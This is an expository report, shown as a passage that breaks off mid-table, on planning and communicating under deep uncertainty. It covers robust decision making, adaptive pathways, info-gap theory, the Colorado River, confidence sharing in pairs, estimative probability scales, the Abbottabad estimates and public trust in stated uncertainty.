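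The calculation also shows that the expandable reservoir is a poor choice for anyone who knows the odds, because even at its best it saves only about £0.8 million on average compared with the better of the other two options. It is more useful when people disagree about the odds. Suppose the two hydrologists from earlier put the chance of the dry future at 5% and 60%.

| Design | Average cost at 5% | Average cost at 60% |
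|---|---|---|
| Large | £100.0 million | £100.0 million |
| Small | £62.2 million | £122.7 million |
| Expandable | £75.2 million | £113.7 million |

The first hydrologist wants the small reservoir and thinks the large one would waste £38 million. The second wants the large one and thinks the small one would waste £23 million. Both think the expandable one would waste only about £13 million or £14 million, so they could agree to build it even though they disagree about the climate.

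### Finding out where a plan fails

Robust decision making applies this idea to decisions with many more than three possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in 2003 at RAND, an American research organisation. It grew out of an argument there about computer simulations of war. When Britain sent a fleet to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the result before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

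A model too crude to predict the future can still help people find the futures in which a plan would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this use of models with the usual one, describing a single best-estimate future. The water company would first list the actions open to it, the results that would count as success, and the things it cannot control, such as rainfall and demand. It would then build a model that connects them, propose a plan, and use the model to test the plan under many combinations of the things it cannot control.

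Suppose customers face rationing in 300 of the 2,000 futures used to test the expandable reservoir. A search program looks for a short description of what these failures have in common. It might find that demand grows by more than 1% a year and raising the dam takes more than eight years in 320 of the futures, and that 240 of those 320 are failures. This description covers 80% of the failures (240/300), and 75% of the futures that fit it are failures (240/320). A looser description would cover more failures but also more futures in which the plan works.

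The company now knows that slow construction is a weakness. It could buy the land and apply for planning permission straight away, then run the revised plan through the same 2,000 futures to see which failures remain. Analysts and decision-makers repeat this until they find a plan whose remaining weaknesses they can accept, or conclude that every plan has serious ones.

Testing so many futures matters because problems can combine. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) argues that planning with a handful of scenarios, or changing one input at a time, misses such combinations. Suppose the reservoir can supply 100 units of water a day and customers use 80. The company can cope if supply alone falls by 15%, to 85, or if demand alone rises by 20%, to 96. If both happen, it is 11 units short, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

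In an early application published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they searched for sets of inputs that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. The search produced 1,611 futures, in which greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies was the most robust policy. The exercise also shows that models can fit the same fifty years of data and still give very different projections for the next fifty.

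Analysts still have to decide what "robust" means. Under a common test, the most robust plan is the one whose regret stays below some limit in the most futures, but the method doesn't determine the right limit. With a limit of £30 million, the expandable reservoir passes in all three futures in the first table, and each of the other designs passes in two. With a limit of £20 million, each of the three designs passes in two.

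Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. One reason is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing whether the policy would work under other forecasts. But the argument doesn't apply to every problem, and for the pumps, minimising the average cost is simpler and probably better.

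### Planning to change the plan

An expandable reservoir is useful only if the company enlarges it in time. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for planning such changes, called adaptive pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its target, and map the measures that could follow it. They then choose what to do now, which signs to watch for, and what they will do when each sign appears. Kwakkel and Haasnoot's *Supporting DMDU* breaks this and similar methods into common building blocks so that analysts can combine them. For example, the company could use a stress test to find out when the original dam would fail, and a pathway to plan what comes next.

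The trigger has to come well before the failure. Suppose raising the dam takes eight years and demand grows by 1% a year. The company must start work when demand reaches about 92% of what the original dam can supply (1/1.01⁸). If demand grows by 2% a year, it must start at about 85%. An adaptive plan therefore still needs a forecast, but only for eight years instead of fifty. The company can also check that forecast against results and correct it.

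A badly chosen trigger will also produce false alarms. Suppose the company plans to raise the dam if three years in a row are as dry as the driest third of years on record. Even if the climate doesn't change and each year is independent of the last, the chance of such a run within fifty years is about 73%. Requiring a longer run would reduce false alarms but leave less time to build.

Fixing the triggers in advance also has a political purpose. Farmers and households may find it easier to agree on a rule before a drought, when they don't know exactly who will lose from it. During a drought, those who know they will lose have a reason to dispute whether the trigger has been reached. The company also has to preserve the options it may need later, since it cannot raise the dam if it has sold the surrounding land for housing.

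*The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) sets planners the task of designing a national water grid. It raises the more basic objection that robust and flexible plans both require planners to think of all the possible futures and measures at the start, so they fall short when something new turns up. Suppose someone invents a cheap way to recycle waste water in 2045. A pathway drawn today would not include it, and a company that followed the pathway mechanically would raise its dam unnecessarily. This is a good reason to redraw the map regularly, but the map is still useful, because the company would have built less in the meantime than if it had chosen the large reservoir.

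### How wrong the best estimate can be

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, measures how wrong a best estimate could be before a plan fails. The company would first set a target, such as no rationing. A plan's robustness is the largest distance h for which the plan meets the target at every value within h of the estimate. Planners prefer the plan with the largest h and don't need to say how likely any of the values are.

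Suppose the best estimate is that the river's flow will fall by 5%. Plan A avoids rationing if the flow falls by up to 15%, so its robustness is 10 percentage points. Plan B uses the existing reservoir until the flow has fallen by 12%, then relies on a second river, which its permit allows it to use only after a fall of 14%. Plan B therefore fails between 12% and 14%, but works again from 14% to 40%. Its robustness is only 7 points, so info-gap theory favours plan A.

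The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich makes this his main criticism. The method searches outwards from one estimate and stops at the first failure, so it ignores what happens further away. But if uncertainty is severe, the true value may be far outside the region searched. If the flow fell by 30%, plan A would fail and plan B would work. Sniedovich, who has called the method "voodoo decision theory", also argues that it is Wald's maximin applied to a small region around the estimate.

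Ben-Haim replies that he is looking for a plan that does well enough, not the plan with the best worst case. If nobody can put a limit on how bad things might get, there may be no worst case to compare. Others defend the method as a way to test a design, since engineers have to start from some estimate and need to know how much error in that estimate the design can tolerate. That seems right for a bridge whose likely loads engineers understand fairly well. Sniedovich's objection is much stronger for the 2060s, because planners would be using the method precisely because nobody trusts the estimate. The company could easily avoid the mistake by testing both plans across the whole range of flows. It would then see the gap in plan B, which it might close by renegotiating the permit.

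### The Colorado River

The dispute over the Colorado River shows what these methods can and can't achieve. The river supplies more than 40 million people in seven US states and two Mexican states. In 1922 the US states signed a compact that allotted 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to each of the river's two basins, Upper and Lower. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the compact relied on an estimate that the river carried about 18 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 1921. Those years were unusually wet, so the states divided up more water than the river usually carries.

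In 2012 the Bureau, which manages the river's dams, and the seven states completed a study of the next fifty years. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* describes how RAND analysts, who joined the team that January, used robust decision making to find the system's weaknesses and compare ways of fixing them. They produced thousands of futures by combining river flows from the historical record, tree rings and climate models with six scenarios of demand for water and two ways of running the reservoirs.

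The analysts then looked for the conditions that caused failures. For the Lower Basin, failure meant Lake Mead, its main reservoir, dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level. This happened in most futures when the river's flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than about 13 million over the driest eight years. The Upper Basin's main risk was failing to let enough water through to the states downstream. That required a much drier river, with a long-term average below about 13.8 million acre-feet and an eight-year average below about 11.2 million. The Lower Basin could therefore fail under conditions close to those already on record, while the Upper Basin would fail only if the climate became worse than the historical one.

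To choose among measures such as conservation, recycling and desalination, the team worked out the best combination for each of many futures. Measures that appeared in nearly all of these combinations were good candidates to start at once. Others could wait until it was clearer which future was coming about.

The study didn't commit anyone to a plan, and the states adopted no single combination of its measures. But some of the river's rules already had triggers. Guidelines from 2007 tied cuts in the Lower Basin to the level of Lake Mead, and an agreement in 2019 added larger cuts. The federal government declared the first official shortage in 2021. It's hard to know how much the study contributed to the 2019 agreement, because falling reservoirs were putting pressure on the states anyway.

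Since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged only about 12 million acre-feet a year, so the Lower Basin has been in roughly the conditions that the study warned about. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reported that Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, had both recently reached record lows. The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026. The seven states missed a February deadline to agree on replacements, so the federal government wrote its own framework, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026).

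That framework sets limits for the next ten years and leaves the details to guidelines that officials expect to rewrite every two years. Lake Powell can release between 5 million and 12 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin can face cuts of up to 3 million. The Upper Basin has only a voluntary target of up to 200,000 acre-feet. This resembles an adaptive plan because it doesn't commit everyone to one view of the climate. However, it doesn't fix in advance what each sign will trigger over the whole ten years, so the states can fight over the details every two years.

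National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* reports that the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 cut Arizona's normal allocation by 27.1%, Nevada's by 16.7% and California's by 10%. Nevada sued three days after the government issued them, claiming, among other things, that officials misapplied the law governing the river and did not consider a reasonable range of alternatives. KTNV's *Federal plan for future management of Colorado River released* reports that Nevada's governor had already called the plan's reductions unrealistic, and predicts that the cuts will raise water prices and take more farmland out of production.

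The stress test identified the danger well, and the states still failed to agree. This doesn't prove the method failed, since nobody knows what the states would have done without it. But the hardest question on the Colorado is who should use less water, and simulating more futures wouldn't have answered it.

### Whether scenarios smuggle in probabilities

Critics of these methods, including many Bayesians, argue that planners who claim to avoid probabilities use them anyway. Leaving a future out is much like giving it a probability of zero. Counting the futures in which a plan fails treats every future in the sample as equally likely, so it has the same problem as assigning equal weights.

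For example, suppose the expandable reservoir fails whenever the river's flow falls by more than 20%. If analysts spread their futures evenly between a 30% fall and a 10% rise, the reservoir fails in 25% of them. If they extend the range to a 50% fall, it fails in 50% of them. The reservoir and the climate are the same in both tests. A board member who read that the plan "fails in a quarter of futures" could easily mistake this for a 25% chance of failure.

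Supporters reply that the important result is the boundary, not the count. The reservoir fails after a 20% fall in flow, however many futures lie on each side of that line. The board can then discuss how likely such a fall is. On this view, robust decision making postpones the argument about probabilities until people know which ones would affect the choice. This reply works as long as the range of futures is wide enough to include the boundary. If analysts had only tested falls of up to 15%, they would have found no failures.

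Another reply is to use a set of probabilities instead of one, as with the two hydrologists. A Bayesian can object that the board should weight the hydrologists by how much it trusts them, but the choice of reservoir then depends on differences in weight that few boards could defend. With equal weights, the chance of a dry future is 32.5%, and the small reservoir is cheapest on average. With 60% of the weight on the second hydrologist, the chance is 38%, which favours the expandable reservoir, and with 65% it is about 41%, which favours the large one.

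A Bayesian can reasonably reply that near these thresholds the average costs are within a few million pounds of each other, so a board that cares only about averages loses little by choosing wrongly. If the board prefers the expandable reservoir because it dreads a £150 million bill, it can give very large losses extra weight and still use probabilities. This is consistent, but the board must agree on the odds and on how much worse a large loss is than a small one. Comparing the designs across a range of odds lets the board postpone both questions, and sometimes avoid them.

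The objection therefore holds against reporting the share of futures in which a plan fails as if it were a probability. It's much weaker against using scenarios to find out how a plan could fail, as long as planners explain how they chose the range.

### What machines can do, and whose losses count

Computers already run the model thousands of times, search for descriptions of the failures and generate new combinations of measures to test. They could also watch for the signs in an adaptive plan, but the company would want a person to confirm an irreversible step such as raising the dam.

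Building the model is harder to automate, because the people affected usually describe the problem in ordinary language. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 Instant could turn such descriptions into working simulations. In one problem, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake, which may become permanently polluted once pollution passes an uncertain threshold. In the other, a wind-power producer bids in an electricity market. The researchers gave ChatGPT a full description of each problem and a brief description of the second. They then corrected it until its output matched the version they had in mind, and repeated each test four times.

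ChatGPT succeeded in every run, but only with human corrections. The lake problem needed between three and four corrections per run on average, and the brief electricity problem needed about six. In the lake run that the paper describes in detail, ChatGPT first treated the pollution threshold as a fixed number. Its program later looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of fixed ones. Such errors are serious in this kind of planning because they can remove the uncertainty the plan is supposed to handle. The program also generated random pollution incorrectly and used a poor method to calculate the threshold. Pei and colleagues warn that such code can run without crashing and still give wrong results. They caught these errors because they had tests ready and, for the lake, a standard program to compare with. A water company modelling its own river would have no finished program to check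 against.

When given the brief description, ChatGPT suggested that some quantities the researchers had treated as constant might change over the long term. The researchers corrected this as a mistake because it didn't match their version of the problem. That was reasonable in a test of consistency, but in real planning such a suggestion might be the most useful thing a model could contribute. The test shows that ChatGPT could reproduce a known problem with help, but it doesn't measure whether language models notice uncertainties that planners have missed.

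Given only the names "local community" and "environmental regulator", ChatGPT also proposed what each group would want and what it could do. This could help a planner who has overlooked a group such as anglers. But both problems in the study were hypothetical, and nobody asked a real community whether ChatGPT had described its interests correctly. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) suggests that language models could also moderate meetings about water and provide information that people with opposing views might see as more neutral, though it presents this as a possibility rather than the result of a trial. People might well object if the company that wants the reservoir chose the model and wrote its instructions.

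Someone also has to decide what counts as a cost, and this can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the small reservoir costs £40 million to build, the large one £100 million and the expandable one at least £60 million, and that farmers and other water users bear the losses from shortages. A company that counted only its own construction costs would find the small reservoir cheapest in the wet, middle and dry futures. It would therefore choose the small reservoir under all three rules and any set of odds. The stress test would show no regret for that choice in any of its 2,000 futures, because the model would leave out the water users' losses.

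## How should people state what they do not know?

Suppose the night operator thinks the strange alarm is a faulty sensor, while the company's chemist, on the phone, thinks the water is contaminated. Each answers about 84% of such questions correctly. If they share only their answers, they can't tell whose is more likely to be right. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would make the pair right no more often than either of them alone.

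Large groups can vote or average their answers. At a livestock fair early in the twentieth century, Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their average was more accurate than the winning guess. But when two people disagree, neither can outvote the other, so they have to tell each other how sure they are if they want to do better than a coin toss.

### When two heads are better than one

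Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how well pairs do this in *Optimally interacting minds*. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people at separate screens saw two displays, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display contained six faint patches, and in one display a single patch had stronger contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and settled on a joint answer.

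Pairs with similar sensitivity did better than their better member alone, even when nobody told them which answers had been right, but pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member alone.

A simple model explains both results. Suppose a contrast difference of D gives each person an impression that equals D on average but varies from trial to trial with standard deviation σ. Sensitivity is s = 1/σ, so a person with less noisy perception has a higher s. In the model, each person shares their impression divided by their own σ, and the pair chooses a display based on the sign of the sum.

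Each shared figure has a standard deviation of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of √2. The average of the sum is D × (s₁ + s₂). Dividing the average by the standard deviation, and leaving out D, gives the joint sensitivity:

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If s₁ is the better member's sensitivity, talking helps the pair only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than s₁, so s₂ must be greater than (√2 − 1) × s₁, or about 41% of s₁. Below that level, the weaker member's figure adds as much noise to the sum as the better member's but too little information to make up for it.

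*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) compares this with an earlier model by Sorkin and colleagues, in which each person shares their impression and its reliability separately. The pair can then give the better member more weight. Joint sensitivity becomes √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. The table applies both models to a contrast that the better member judges correctly 84% of the time.

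| Weaker member's sensitivity, as a share of the better one's | Weaker member alone | Pair sharing one combined figure | Pair sharing impression and reliability separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 60% | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| 41% | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% | 85% |

The real pairs' results fitted the model with one combined figure. Pairs with very unequal members did much worse than the other model predicts. Someone who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't tell whether the speaker saw something striking or is a good observer who saw something faint. The 41% threshold comes from a task with faint patches and may not apply to alarms, where people draw on knowledge as well as eyesight. But the company can reduce the same problem by recording how often each person's past judgements were right.

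### Matching each other's confidence

When people share how confident they are, it helps only if the more confident person is more often right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse as a result. For example, someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia may overrule a partner who hesitantly suggests Canberra.

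People also adjust their confidence to the person they are talking to. Bang and colleagues found that members of a pair tend to express certainty and doubt about as often as their partner does, whatever their skill. This works well when both are equally skilled, and is reasonable when neither knows who is better. It works badly when one is much better, because the less skilled member then wins about as many arguments as the more skilled one.

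Suppose the chemist is right on 90% of alarms and the operator on 60%, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 54% of alarms and disagree on 42%. If matching means that each gets their way in half of the disagreements, the pair is right on 75% of alarms (54% + 21%), so the company would do better to ask the chemist alone.

Matching a partner's confidence can change what people believe or only what they say. In the experiments in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, people who received no feedback matched their partner's confidence and also changed how much further information they looked for, which suggests that their private confidence had changed. People who received feedback and had to follow a fixed rule for joint decisions matched their partner's stated confidence but did not change how much information they looked for. In both cases, it should help if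 the operator and the chemist each write down an estimate before they talk.

Agreeing on what expressions of confidence mean is still useful. Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs whose language for confidence became more alike improved more in accuracy. The operator and the chemist should mean the same thing by "fairly sure", but they shouldn't say it equally often if one of them knows much more.

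### Words and numbers

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65%. The official was shocked, because he and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

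Kent's remedy was to give a few phrases fixed meanings. He and a colleague first listed eleven phrases and gave each one odds, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could justify. They then started with the odds instead and settled on five levels between certainty and impossibility. Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it with words such as "serious" or "distinct".

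Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and that many readers would take away only a general impression however carefully analysts chose their words. He admitted there was some truth in this. He never got his chart printed in the back of every estimate, but later official scales use the same idea.

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives US intelligence analysts seven levels of likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. The table compares the main terms.

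| Term or nearest equivalent | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | no separate level | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | no separate level | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

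A 60% chance is "about even" on Kent's scale and "likely" on ODNI's. Kent's scale has no phrase for a 15% chance. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "likely" can include a 99% chance. Someone who reads both climate and intelligence reports would have to learn two definitions of the same words.

Most readers don't learn the definitions. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about many other expressions. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and tended to interpret the probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

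Where the numbers appear also matters. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used ODNI's terms. Without definitions, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%. Showing the ranges only when readers clicked to open a table or moved the mouse over the term made little difference, so a glossary in the back of every estimate might not have helped Kent much. Even with the range in brackets, people misread about a third of the terms, which is a good argument for writing "about 30%" instead of the term.

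Analysts resist giving percentages because a percentage seems more precise than the evidence justifies. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Samuel Wilson, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The comparison is not quite fair, since forecasters make thousands of similar predictions and soon see the results. But saying that an attack "may well" happen doesn't make the estimate any less uncertain, and nobody can check it later because no outcome could prove it wrong.

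Words also hide differences between small chances. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. ODNI's scale now defines "remote" as 1% to 5% but has no term for anything rarer. A water company needs very different precautions for a 1% chance of poisoning a town than for a one-in-a-million chance.

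### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

A single percentage does not show how much evidence supports it. The operator might give two alarms a 50% chance of being real, the first because half of 400 earlier alarms of the same type were real, and the second because she has no idea.

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often use "confidence" to mean the strength of the evidence, whereas elsewhere in this report it means the probability that an answer is right. The two meanings are easy to mix up because "I'm highly confident that it will rain" normally means that rain is very likely. *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises a US intelligence estimate on Iran for stating "high confidence" in its judgements without giving a likelihood.

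The IPCC rates confidence and likelihood on separate scales. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. The IPCC uses likelihood terms only when it can estimate a probability, and normally only when confidence is high. This avoids precise odds based on weak evidence, but it often leaves planners with no odds for the least understood dangers, and they still have to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

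Under ODNI's rules, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They may write, "Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." This example comes from a research note by the US National Intelligence University (NIU), which also gives one it calls nonsensical, in which an invasion is almost certain but confidence is low. It is hard to see how evidence that supports only low confidence could justify near certainty.

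The rule has not ended the confusion. NIU's note, based on information up to April 2019, reports that agencies still defined confidence differently and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also finds that the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence ratings. For example, a reliable spy's report of a coming invasion makes the invasion seem more likely and also strengthens the evidence for it. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried changing only the format, with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the source material, then dropped the scheme.

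Stating uncertainty is difficult partly because "confidence" can mean several things. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would change with new information. The estimates President Obama heard in 2011 show why it helps to separate these.

### The Abbottabad estimates

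In spring 2011, US intelligence officials were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to accounts collected by Friedman and Zeckhauser, the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most people at a key meeting said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the range of estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

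The spread in the estimates mostly showed how differently people interpreted the same evidence, though it looked like a measure of how uncertain that evidence was. Morell said that everyone had the same intelligence and that the differences came from past experience. He had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, which had made him cautious. The lowest figure came from a group told to argue against the main view. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, added to the confusion by describing the estimates as percentages of "confidence".

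Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the advisers should have combined their figures before the meeting. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the average is 69%, well above Obama's fifty-fifty. Leaving out the 40%, which came from the group that had to argue the other side, raises the average to 78%. They also argue that "between 40% and 80%" means the same as "60%" for a choice made now, unless some part of the range is more plausible than the rest.

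Averaging works only if people have the same information. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that it is secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but each has evidence that the other lacks, so the combined estimate should be higher than both. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, whether or not an attack is coming, the odds of an attack are

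(30/70) × (40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%. The analysts need to exchange evidence before anyone averages their numbers.

The estimate also has to help the president decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest stating how much it might change by a given date. They imagine three versions of a 70% estimate, each with a statement of how much it might change over the next month.

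| What analysts expect to learn within a month | Where the 70% may move |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some useful evidence | 5% chance of falling to 0%, 20% chance of falling to 50%, 75% chance of rising to 80% |
| Possibly decisive evidence | 15% chance of falling to 0%, 35% chance of rising to 100%, 50% chance of staying at 70% |

Suppose the president would order a raid if the chance was above 55%. In the first case, nothing he could learn would change his decision, so waiting would only give bin Laden more time to notice that someone was watching. In the third case, there is a 15% chance that waiting would prevent a pointless raid. In every row, the possible future estimates average 70%. If they averaged 80%, the analysts would already expect to raise their estimate and should do so now.

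The proposal for a single figure is harder to accept in full. Someone who accepts the Bayesian view can act on the average, but the earlier objections to relying on one set of odds apply here too. Even a Bayesian would want to know why one adviser said 95% and another 40%, in case one had noticed something the others missed. A president could receive the combined figure first, then a short account of why the advisers disagreed.

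US forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound that May. This doesn't prove the 95% estimate was the best one, because an event with a 60% chance also happens more often than not.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

People who have to announce bad or doubtful news often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

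| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but caused no statistically clear loss of trust. The sentence reduced trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while a sentence lowered it by 0.55. The effect of a range on trust in the source was close to zero, while a sentence lowered that trust by 0.21 standard deviations.

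This doesn't prove that words themselves cause distrust, because the sentence also contained less information than the range. The range shows that the unemployment figure is unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't indicate how far off it could be. People should therefore state how large the uncertainty is.

Small changes in format also had some effect on trust. In the third experiment, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 less when the text added "±99,000", but not when it gave the same uncertainty as a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The fourth experiment, on migration, found no clear drop in trust with either format. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. Halving or doubling the range made little difference to how uncertain a number seemed, so writers may need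 to say outright that a range is wide.

In the migration experiment, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less in every version, but they responded to the stated uncertainty no differently from anyone else.

In a test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the headline rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain, but did not detectably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but did not affect trust in its source.

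People can react to the same range in opposite ways, and an average can hide this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of health risks in which giving a range made the government seem honest or competent to 25% to 49% of people, and dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%. In small focus groups on breast screening, a range confused women with less education and reduced their trust, while women with more education generally wanted to see it.

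Some loss of trust in a number is also reasonable, because someone who had assumed that the unemployment figure was exact should trust it a little less after learning that it isn't. The results are reassuring about official statistics from human sources, but van der Bles and colleagues measured trust immediately after people read a text. A water company has the same customers for decades, so it would also need to know how they react when it declares the water safe and later has to correct itself.

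### A statement for the alarm

At 02:40 the operator has to tell the night manager about the strange alarm. The following message, with invented details, would be more useful than saying that contamination is "a serious possibility".

| Part | Message at 02:40 |
|---|---|
| Assessment | There is about a 30% chance that the water in the eastern main is unsafe. This is my judgement, as we have no record of similar alarms. |
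| Known | Two sensors have shown a sharp rise in dissolved salts since 02:10. The work log shows that no crew flushed the main tonight. |
| Not known | The cause. The readings match nothing on our list, so it may be something we haven't thought of. |
| Not checked | Nobody has tested the water itself, phoned the factory beside the main, or found out whether the two sensors share a power supply. |
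| What would change this | A crew is going to test the water by hand. There is about a one in four chance that the test will confirm the rise, and I would then put the chance of unsafe water at 90%. If the result is normal, I would put it at 10%, because the test can't detect every poison. |
| By when | The crew will have a result by 03:30. The water will reach the first homes at 04:15, and closing the valve takes 15 minutes, so you need to decide by 04:00. The chemist can't get here before 04:40. |

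The estimates are consistent, since 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. The manager can also see that it is worth waiting for the test, because the result will arrive half an hour before the deadline and could change the decision. Waiting for the chemist would mean missing the deadline.

The list of things nobody has checked prevents a common misunderstanding. If the message mentioned only the two sensors, the manager might assume that they were independent and that someone had ruled out a shared fault. With the list, he can ask someone to check the power supply while the crew is on its way.

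The operator also keeps the chance of contamination separate from how bad it would be. If she raised her estimate from 30% to 70% because poisoning a town would be terrible, the harm would count twice, because the manager will also weigh it when he decides whether to close the valve. If she thinks he should close it even at 30%, she can say so in a separate sentence.

At 03:30 the crew reports that the hand test was normal. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the last one. The operator can do the same in two lines, by saying that this result has lowered the chance of unsafe water from 30% to 10% and that nobody has reached the factory yet. The manager has until 04:00 to decide whether 10% is low enough to leave the valve open.

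## Do people decide better when a machine says it is unsure?

The company's software could attach a statement like the operator's to every label it gives an alarm. This would help only if it made her doubt the wrong labels more than the right ones. Someone reading a language model's answer usually gets no such statement, even though developers can calculate a confidence figure for the answer.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

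In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's ordinary explanation of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities. In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The "matched wording" columns cover only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence.

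| Model | Calibration error of the model | Of people, ordinary explanation | Of people, matched wording | AUROC of the model | Of people, ordinary explanation | Of people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
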